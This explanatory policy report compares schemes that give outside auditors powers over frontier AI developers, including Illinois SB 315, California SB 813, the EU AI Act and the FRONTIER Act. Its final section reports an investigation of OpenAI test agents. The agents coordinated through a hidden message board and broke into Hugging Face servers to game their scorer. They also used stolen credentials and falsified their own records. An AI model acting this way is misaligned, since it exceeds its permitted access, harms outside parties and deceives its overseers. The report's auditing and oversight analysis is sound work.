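# Deputizing independent outsiders to enforce safety rules on frontier AI developers

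## What does it mean to deputize outsiders, and who might be chosen?

Six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have told the White House that they will each hire an external safety auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Such an auditor might be allowed to read whatever the company hands over, demand to see the rest, warn the government, or stop a model from going on sale.

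To deputize a private person or body is to give them, by law or formal agreement, part of the state's work of enforcing rules. States have done this in other fields with security guards, litigants, neighbourhood forums and vigilante groups. Proposals to deputize outsiders to enforce rules on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, go back at least to 2019.

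The terminology is not yet settled. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "evaluation" for any measurement or analysis of a model, a system or the organization that runs it, and "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit, which may involve both, is a systematic, evidence-based examination that lets other people rely on a company's claims or on its compliance with a standard.

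### A ladder of powers

The powers an outsider might hold run from what any member of the public may do to what states mostly keep for themselves.

| Power | What the outsider may do |
|---|---|
| To look | Test the public product and publish the result |
| To demand access | Require the company to open systems, records and staff that it keeps from the public |
| To report to the state | Send findings to a regulator, whether or not the company agrees |
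| To certify | Issue a finding with legal effect, such as protection in court |
| To sue | Bring the company before a judge over a breach |
| To order a halt | Stop a release or a training run |
| To punish | Fine, suspend or expel |

An outsider who can demand access can learn much more than one who can only test the public product. A tester who sends questions to a chatbot through its public interface can learn whether it will ever encourage self-harm. But as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, that tester can't see how often real users ask such questions, which filters shaped the answers, or whether the company has since changed the model. Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that most evaluators had only the access an ordinary customer has, and that outsiders depended on a developer's goodwill for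 anything more. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, lists guaranteed access among the questions that plans for a new American testing body still leave open.

Three proposals from 2026 differ over who could stop a dangerous release, but none lets outsiders order it themselves. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for private verifiers, compares the three. OpenAI's blueprint gives the government an advisory role, a draft bill in Congress lets attorneys general ask a court for an injunction, and Anthropic's framework would let the government block a model that outside assessors judge unacceptably risky.

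Private bodies can hold the power to punish. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a membership organization of US securities brokers, fines, suspends and expels its members, and expelled firms can no longer operate in the market. FINRA works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve its rules.

An outsider need not gain powers in a fixed order. A campaign group, for example, may be able to sue a company that has never given it inside access.

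### Critics, contractors and officers

The same test of a model carries different weight depending on whom the tester acts for. A volunteer critic chooses what to test and what to publish, but the company has no obligations to her and can close her account. A contractor needs the company's permission to get access, and her contract may limit what she examines and publishes. An officer acting for the state has legal authority, so the company cannot turn her away, and she must report to the public authority she acts for.

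So far, an auditor hired under the White House accord is a contractor. Duball describes the arrangement as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Assessors with more access to a developer tend to be less independent of it. On a scale from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), a US digital-rights nonprofit, a company that assesses itself has privileged access and the least independence. Deputizing is meant to provide both by giving an independent person a legal right of entry. Some schemes do this only in part. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would require the largest developers to retain independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to assess them. The IVOs would report to federal overseers, which resembles an officer's job, but developers would typically select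 and pay their own IVO. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to this arrangement.

Commercial audit firms are obvious candidates. They already handle confidential records under professional rules, so certification would suit them, and a statute could also empower them to demand access and report to a regulator. But there are fewer independent firms than the size of the market suggests. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, but third-party firms made up a relatively small portion of it.

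Nonprofit evaluators have more experience with frontier models. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits in the field. These evaluators mostly have the power only to inspect, with some extra access when developers invite them. Their budgets are modest. AVERI, the institute that Brundage founded to promote frontier audits, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Small organizations like these can easily come to depend on money from the companies they assess. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund to address this danger.

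Bug-bounty researchers look for flaws in response to standing offers of payment for reporting them. They may examine a system within the terms of the offer, but usually have no other power. In ordinary software, they have established reporting channels and some legal protection. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, an account of an October 2024 workshop, found neither in place for general-purpose AI.

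Watchdog groups, such as consumer and civil-liberties organizations, can study public products and complain to a regulator, but developers don't have to give them inside access. Where the law grants these groups a private right of action, they can sue over a breach without waiting for the government.

### The case for using them

The main argument for deputizing outsiders is that governments know too little about frontier models. Regulators of cars and medical devices could buy the product, crash it or take it apart, and draw on published science and patents. Hadfield argues that regulators cannot learn about frontier models this way, because companies keep most of what is known about them as trade secrets and no settled science predicts how a model will behave. Legislators therefore struggle to write useful tests into law, and the tests they do write soon become outdated.

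Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also notes that fixed government pay scales and slow recruitment can keep experts away, though he concedes that by most accounts the British and American AI safety institutes hired well. His evidence on budgets is stronger. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on AI chips, often had support from both parties in Congress but, in Ball's account, still lacked the funds to do the job properly and relied on outdated computer systems. Ball expects private donors to be more generous, and he thinks rival developers would share sensitive safety information more readily with a neutral private body than with a regulator that might use it against them.

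Brundage and colleagues add that private auditing keeps power over AI from concentrating in one institution. Under their proposal, public authorities would still set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones.

These reasons are not equally good. Without a right of entry, a private auditor would know no more than a civil servant, so the argument from knowledge supports compulsory access more directly than it supports hiring outsiders. Speed and pay do favour outsiders, provided enough competent ones exist. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, says the supply is nascent and few organizations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely.

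### Regulatory markets and private governance

Hadfield has worked out the fullest version of the idea with Jack Clark. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would itself be subject to the scheme. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) starts from two problems: governments cannot turn their aims into technical requirements fast enough, and leaving the job to industry standards bodies lets private actors decide how much risk the public should bear.

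In a regulatory market, the government sets only the required outcome. Hadfield's example for biological risk is that a model must not raise the likelihood that a non-state group could develop a bioweapon above what it already is with existing methods that don't use AI. Private regulators then apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. Every developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, and may switch between them. The regulator designs the tests, sets technical and organizational requirements, and checks that the developer meets them. A developer in good standing with its regulator is also in good standing with the government, and one without a regulator faces penalties. The government audits the regulators, and one that becomes too lenient can lose its licence and therefore all its customers.

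Competition among regulators should draw investment into better testing methods. It should also make the threat of losing a licence believable, since other regulators can take over the customers. With only two or three competent firms, a government would hesitate to close one.

A second difficulty is measuring how well a private regulator performs. Vehicle accidents and fraudulent payments happen often enough for an official to judge the regulator by results. Attacks with AI-designed pathogens will hopefully be too rare for that, so for the gravest risks the government would have to judge the quality of the tests themselves. This is much of the technical work that the scheme was supposed to spare it. Hadfield accepts that the model depends entirely on the government's ability to regulate the regulators, but she thinks this is easier than regulating developers directly, partly because the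 regulators would be fewer and the government could demand their data.

Dean Ball's "private governance" proposal borrows from this design but makes joining voluntary. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses technically credible private bodies that are independent of the industry. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards and audits its member developers once a year. A developer that passes receives a safe harbor, in this case protection from tort lawsuits (claims for injury or loss) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The protection lapses if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it never covers harm from the developer's own use of a model.

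To guard against lax certifiers, Ball would let the commission revoke a private body's licence if it finds that the body ignored violations. Every developer certified there would immediately lose its shield, which gives careful companies a reason to avoid certifiers known for leniency. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and would reserve it for serious misconduct. A commission may be reluctant to use it even then, because it would also penalize companies that had done nothing wrong.

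The two plans differ on who decides how safe is safe enough. Hadfield and Clark leave that decision to government. Ball lets the private bodies set the standards and would have the commission review mainly whether an applicant is technically able to certify. Under his plan, injured people would also give up a legal claim they might otherwise have had. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. That could happen most easily when a certificate blocks lawsuits. The AI Frontiers essay would replace both plans with compulsory liability insurance.

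### Effectiveness, capture and accountability

An outsider is effective if developers break the rules less often, or do less harm, than they would have without her. The number of audits she completes is poor evidence of this, and so is a clean report unless readers know how thoroughly she investigated. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest she can rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so even a competent and honest auditor could today approve a company that had misled her.

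An enforcer is captured when it serves the party it polices, or another private interest, instead of the public. The economist George Stigler treated capture as a predictable result of regulation. It can happen without bribery. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) traces it to gaps in expertise, the movement of staff between regulator and industry, and control of the agenda. Groups outside the regulated industry can also capture an enforcer. Ball expects lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry to press any central AI regulator for rules that protect their own work from competition.

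Hadfield argues that private regulators are probably no more likely than public ones to be captured by the companies they oversee, and perhaps less likely, because revenue from customers pays for expertise and losing their licence would end their business. This argument rests on incentives, but private regulators also have an incentive to be lenient. A verifier of frontier models would have only a handful of possible customers, and losing any one of them would hurt its revenue.

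Accountability means that if an outsider errs or abuses her position, someone can call her to account and she faces a penalty. That could be a licensing agency, a court or the person she harmed. A contractor answers mainly to her client. For auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of US public companies.

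An enforcer can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a verifier might catch real faults but be lenient with its largest customer, or it might be honest but accountable to no one.

### Enforcement as a chain

Enforcing a rule requires people who can detect a breach, prove it, decide the case with authority, and impose a sanction. FINRA does all of this for its own rules, while the SEC enforces the securities laws when a broker breaks them. Most of the candidates in AI would have far fewer of these powers. A bug-bounty researcher can detect a breach, and an auditor with access to internal records may also be able to prove it. A watchdog group with a right to sue can take its proof to a judge, who decides the case.

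Improving one step of enforcement does little to deter breaches if another step stays weak. Suppose an auditor raises the share of breaches detected from 30% to 90%, every detected breach is proven, and officials penalize one in twenty proven breaches. The chance that a breach leads to a penalty rises from 1.5% to 4.5%, which gives a developer inclined to cut corners little more reason to comply.

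Publicity can partly make up for an outsider's lack of formal penalties. Ball suggests that a certificate may matter more to developers than an ordinary government fine, because they need the trust of corporate customers, especially in regulated industries. An outsider who can publish a damaging finding therefore has some power to punish developers, even if no law grants it. A contractor has that power only if her contract lets her publish.

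## What powers over AI developers have governments given to outsiders?

Governments have given outsiders some rights to inspect frontier developers and some channels for warning officials, but no outsider can yet order a developer to do anything. The European Commission can appoint outside experts to examine a model. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. The other American measures are mostly voluntary schemes or bills that Congress has not passed.

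### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law made Illinois the first American state to require third-party audits of AI models, as the law firm DLA Piper noted in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). California and New York already had similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws, which all concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a published document in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. Only Illinois requires someone outside the company to check whether the company follows its framework.

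According to another law firm, Cooley, the audits apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue over $500 million. Each must retain an auditor from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first reaches that size. Cooley and DLA Piper agree about the audits, but Cooley says the whole law takes effect in 2028, while DLA Piper says the developers' other duties begin in 2027.

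The developer chooses and retains its auditor, so it presumably pays the firm too. Auditors need relevant expertise, must be free of specified conflicts of interest, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. They get access to all the materials they need, but must follow the developer's security protocols and confidentiality rules.

They report on whether the developer has met the law's requirements for its framework, assess its internal controls, and recommend improvements. They do not have to decide whether a model is safe to release. The developer defines its own risk thresholds, so a company with a lenient framework could follow it fully and receive a clean report.

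Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify the redactions. It must keep the unredacted text for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but DLA Piper points out that no provision gives a state body an explicit right to see it. The officials who might bring a case would therefore start from a version that the developer had redacted.

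Auditors cannot impose penalties, which run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat. The $3 million maximum is at most 0.6% of a covered developer's yearly revenue. Audit findings may still harm a developer, because regulators and private litigants can use them as evidence. Cooley warns its clients that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators. It advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which lets a company keep some communications with its lawyers out of court. If developers conduct much of the audit through their lawyers, the public version may contain little.

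### California, Connecticut and Virginia

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organizations under the state's Government Operations Agency. It takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The framework will set requirements for the organizations' expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess, and working groups will help identify safety standards.

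Developers don't have to use an IVO, so an IVO cannot require a developer to let it in. The scheme sets no penalty for a bad assessment, and a developer that expects one can choose not to request an assessment.

Newsom signed a version of SB 813 that keeps the outside assessors but drops the legal shield in an earlier version. That shield, which resembled Dean Ball's safe harbor, would have protected certified developers when people sued them over harm from their models. Some commentators list SB 813 among California's failed bills, but that description fits only the earlier version. Dropping the shield avoids the danger that CDT described, of a certificate that protects companies more than the public. It also removes the main legal reason for a developer to volunteer, leaving only commercial reasons, such as reassuring a cautious corporate customer.

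The second bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. The registry can help buyers find auditors, but a listed auditor still needs a developer's invitation to conduct an audit.

SB 53, California's main frontier AI law, relies on disclosure. Developers must report the extent to which they used third-party evaluators, but they don't have to submit to an audit. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad.

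Connecticut has chosen to start with a pilot of up to five IVOs. Virginia's SB 384 only directs state officials to study whether an IVO framework would be feasible and what effect it would have. It gives verifiers no powers.

### The White House accord

The accord that six developers reached with the White House on 29 September 2026 is the only American measure that requires frontier companies to hire auditors this year. The White House's SI Force set the deadline at 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

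A company meets that deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor has not started work. The accord sets no date for finishing the work and no penalties. No statute backs it, so auditors' contracts determine what they see and whom they may tell.

The companies may still have reasons to keep their promises. Hashim and colleagues describe a Senate proposal to require government approval before release as, in effect, a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach. A developer that needs officials' goodwill to release its next model would be unwise to break a promise to them. But that pressure could disappear with a change of policy or president, and it doesn't ensure that audits are thorough.

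### The European Union's experts

Outsiders have stronger rights in the European Union. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission selects its 60 members, who must be independent of the companies that provide AI systems.

The panel's distinctive power is to send qualified alerts to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel may send one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or if it thinks that a model meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the developer. The alert must give the facts and reasons behind the suspicion.

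The Commission may investigate after an alert, but it does not have to. The panel cannot enter a developer's premises or demand its documents. If the panel needs information, it can ask the Commission to request it from the developer.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself when the documents a developer has supplied are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. It may appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to do this work. The Commission can require access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.

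These experts resemble the officers described earlier, because the developer does not choose them and they report to the Commission. The Commission can act on their findings by requiring a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has had these enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

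The weak point is that outside experts can evaluate a model only if the Commission decides to open an evaluation and bring them in. The only step they can take on their own initiative is to issue an alert.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives outsiders a more regular role. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with systemic-risk models agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models, in addition to their own testing, and to include any resulting reports in their submissions to the AI Office.

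The Code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. Few organizations can test frontier models well, so the second exception could apply often. Evaluators under the Code are contractors, since the developer appoints them and arranges their access.

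### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan for licensed verifiers is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. They developed it as part of a larger framework, the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

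The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) would subject the biggest companies to two kinds of outside review. A compliance auditor would check each year whether a developer had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. This would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need an IVO, which would have the harder job of judging whether their frameworks and practices were good enough.

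The bill defines "good enough" as reducing catastrophic risk to the point where a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage, for example because a model helped someone build a weapon or escaped its developer's control. An IVO might therefore have to weigh the value of faster drug discovery against a small chance of an engineered epidemic. Under the bill, an official would approve the IVO's method in advance and the IVO would apply it.

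**Licensing.** That official would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Applicants would submit a plan describing their tests and metrics, their procedure for prescribing fixes, how they would keep their methods up to date, and their staff's qualifications. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation.

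Any applicant may struggle to meet that standard. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls the assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge, partly because it is hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences. IVOs could subcontract specialized work while remaining responsible for it, so a small nonprofit that knew how to test for biological risks could take part without running a whole assessment.

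The largest developers would have a year to retain an IVO, starting only when the Under Secretary had licensed one with capacity for new clients. The Under Secretary could take 180 days to write the licensing rules, so developers might not have to retain an IVO until a year and a half after the bill became law, or later.

**Selection and payment.** The developer would hire an IVO from among the licensed bodies. The bill lets a developer pay its compliance auditor but forbids it to make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The section on IVOs has no such rule about fees and leaves the matter to the Under Secretary's regulations, which must address conflicts of interest and require IVOs to disclose their funding. If the regulations went no further, an IVO's income could depend on the company it was judging.

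An IVO could ask for unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff, and the developer would have to provide whatever was reasonably necessary. The developer could impose security rules if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe in its report any limits, including these security rules, that materially restricted the assessment.

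The IVO would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the government would not have to rely on a copy the developer had redacted. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it was doing about any recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary a response that included this opinion and publish a redacted version of the report. If new evidence overturned an earlier finding that the risks were under control, the IVO would have seven days to report it.

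The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a result. If a different IVO did it, this would be a back-check, a second inspection to find out whether the first inspector told the truth. The bill does not set a minimum number of back-checks.

A developer that refused access, failed to report or misled the Under Secretary could face a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. The consequences of having weak safeguards are less clear. Suppose an IVO found that a company had poor protection against theft of its model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and the company agreed to fix only half the problem. The IVO could declare the plan inadequate. The U.S. House text sets no specific fine for leaving the other half unfixed, although the Under Secretary's regulations would have to address when corrective action is mandatory.

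IVOs could refer violations to the federal attorney general and to state attorneys general who had opted in to receive them. Only those officials could go to court, where they could seek fines and an injunction ordering the developer to comply.

If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding to renew it. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

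The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, its plan was misleading or it seriously failed to follow that plan, among other grounds. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the failing and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer had not carried out. This rule would give IVOs a strong reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to list many minor weaknesses, mainly to protect themselves later.

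The bill's fines apply to developers, so an IVO that lied in a report would mainly risk its licence. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

The July bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending with Energy and Commerce. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

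The main change concerns the states, which the July version would have barred from imposing new duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so the bill would have displaced the country's only compulsory frontier audit before it began. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill does not override stronger state laws, but it still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan has said the two are still talking.

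### The MONITOR Act and other proposals

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It too would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and rely on IVOs to assess models, but it would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

An IVO's work could therefore carry more weight than under the FRONTIER Act. That bill lets a developer release a model unless an official intervenes, so if an IVO misses a danger or reports it late, the model stays on sale. Where release requires approval, the government would still make the decision, but the developer has to wait for it, and an unfinished or unfavourable assessment could delay the launch. That would also increase the pressure on IVOs, since a delay of a few weeks can cost a developer far more than the assessment itself.

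Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three federal proposals, but it would put government evaluators inside the companies instead of relying on private verifiers.

None of the three is law, and any that the current Congress does not pass before it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, in which Democrats will hold the majority.

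State legislators have also proposed giving outsiders a role, in a Massachusetts Senate provision and in New York's S10373. Illinois is still the only state that requires an audit.

### The measures side by side

The table covers the measures with the clearest terms. "Developer" in the second column means that the company being examined selects the outsider.

| Measure | Who chooses and pays | Access | Who gets the findings | After a bad finding | Status |
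|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 auditor | Developer | All necessary materials, under the developer's security rules | Developer; state and public get a redacted copy | State may seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Enacted; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 IVO | Developer decides whether to take part | By agreement | By agreement | No penalty under the scheme | Enacted; starts 1 January 2027 |
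| White House accord auditor | Developer | By agreement | By agreement | No penalty | Under way; hiring deadline 31 December 2026 |
| EU scientific panel | Commission | Through Commission requests for information | AI Office | Commission may investigate | In force |
| EU appointed experts | Commission | The model, including source code | Commission | Commission may fine, restrict or withdraw | In force |
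| EU Code of Practice evaluator | Developer | Arranged by the developer for testing | Developer, then AI Office | Commission may follow up | In operation for signatories |
| FRONTIER Act compliance auditor | Developer; fee may not depend on result | All reasonably necessary information | Developer; officials and public get a redacted copy | Attorneys general may sue over a breach | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act IVO | Developer, from a licensed list; fee rules left to regulation | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Under Secretary and developer together | Referral to officials, who may sue or suspend the model | Bill |

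Under the measures in force or enacted, only the EU's panel and appointed experts are chosen by a public authority instead of the developer. They also have the least regular work, since the Commission may go years without opening an evaluation. The Illinois auditors will return every year but will work for the company they examine. Under the FRONTIER Act, outsiders would visit frequently and report directly to the government, but the developer would still hire them.

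### How far up the ladder?

The California, Connecticut and White House schemes give outsiders the lowest level of power, which is whatever extra access a developer agrees to give. California's registry and Virginia's study give them no extra access. An evaluator under the EU Code is slightly better placed because signatories have promised to arrange outside testing, but it cannot require a particular company to give it access.

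Illinois auditors will have the second step, a right of access, but not the third, a right to report to the state, because the developer redacts their findings before passing them on. The FRONTIER Act's compliance auditors would be in the same position.

The EU's scientific panel can report to the state without the developer's consent, but it has no direct access. The experts the Commission appoints to evaluate a model have direct access and can also report without consent. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would have both powers too, and would be required to report in an emergency.

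The next step is certification, which means issuing a finding with legal effect. The first version of SB 813 would have allowed certification, but the signed law does not. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an IVO's approval would give the developer no protection in court. The MONITOR Act comes closest, because an IVO's assessment would inform a decision on whether a company may release its model.

None of these laws, bills or accords lets an outsider sue a developer, halt a model or impose a fine. Those powers stay with attorneys general, the Commerce Department, the courts and the European Commission. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to act.

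## What have outside evaluators managed to check inside AI companies?

METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents is the fullest example of outsiders examining a frontier developer from the inside. In July 2026 the agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's team read the agents' private reasoning and interviewed OpenAI staff, which no ordinary customer could do. But OpenAI chose the period METR could examine, supplied the evidence and the AI that read most of it, and could remove non-public information from the report.

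### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. Perhaps 30–40% of the tasks were impossible because the weakness did not offer a way in. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages.

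*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

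About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. An evaluator limited to testing public products would not have encountered it.

### Seven questions

METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how their reasoning developed, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed to the misconduct.

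The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned repairs. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it has said that agents were using unauthorized message boards during training from May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

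The investigators could therefore explain what the agents had done, but a regulator deciding whether OpenAI could safely continue would have needed answers to most of the excluded questions.

### Six days instead of two

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because the first sets of data were incomplete.

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning, and then about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators could not tell how much of the attack the selection covered, so they tested it on the second visit. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board, picked out the 15 about Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. They found the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated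 the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI had earlier preferred to use the smaller set because assembling a wider one would take much longer. After the test, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators already had some of these. They again sampled 100 messages and could link 99 to agents in the enlarged set of about 1,300 transcripts. Because some transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

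On the third visit, the investigators learned that agents had falsified parts of their own records. An agent could appear to run one command while the computer ran another or returned a made-up result. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified steps. All the falsifications they found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler cases. If they had left after two days as planned, they would have missed the falsification and based their account of the attack on less than a third of the evidence.

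Some limits remained even after six days. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They could not run the prototype, which OpenAI had locked away after the attack, even from its own researchers, so they could not repeat the tasks under different conditions to test what had caused the behaviour. They ran twelve automated searches across the full set of transcripts but had no time to read most of the results from three of them.

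### An AI model did most of the reading

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A token is a fragment of text that a language model processes, about three-quarters of a word. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them all.

The investigators gave most of this work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR took no payment for the investigation but accepted free credits for the model, and estimated that the team used about $400,000 worth. That is about $333 for each of the 1,200 agents, or a little under $6 for each message or file. These figures don't include the investigators' time.

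GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI supplied the investigators' tool, funded the investigation and was its subject. In *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported that the investigators warned that relying on OpenAI's model could weaken their investigation.

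In their own report, the investigators describe an analysis agent that missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, an error they did not notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first had been too critical.

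The investigators found no specific instance of the model lying to them, but they could not rule out that it had "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture", and they doubted they would have noticed. According to TNW, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

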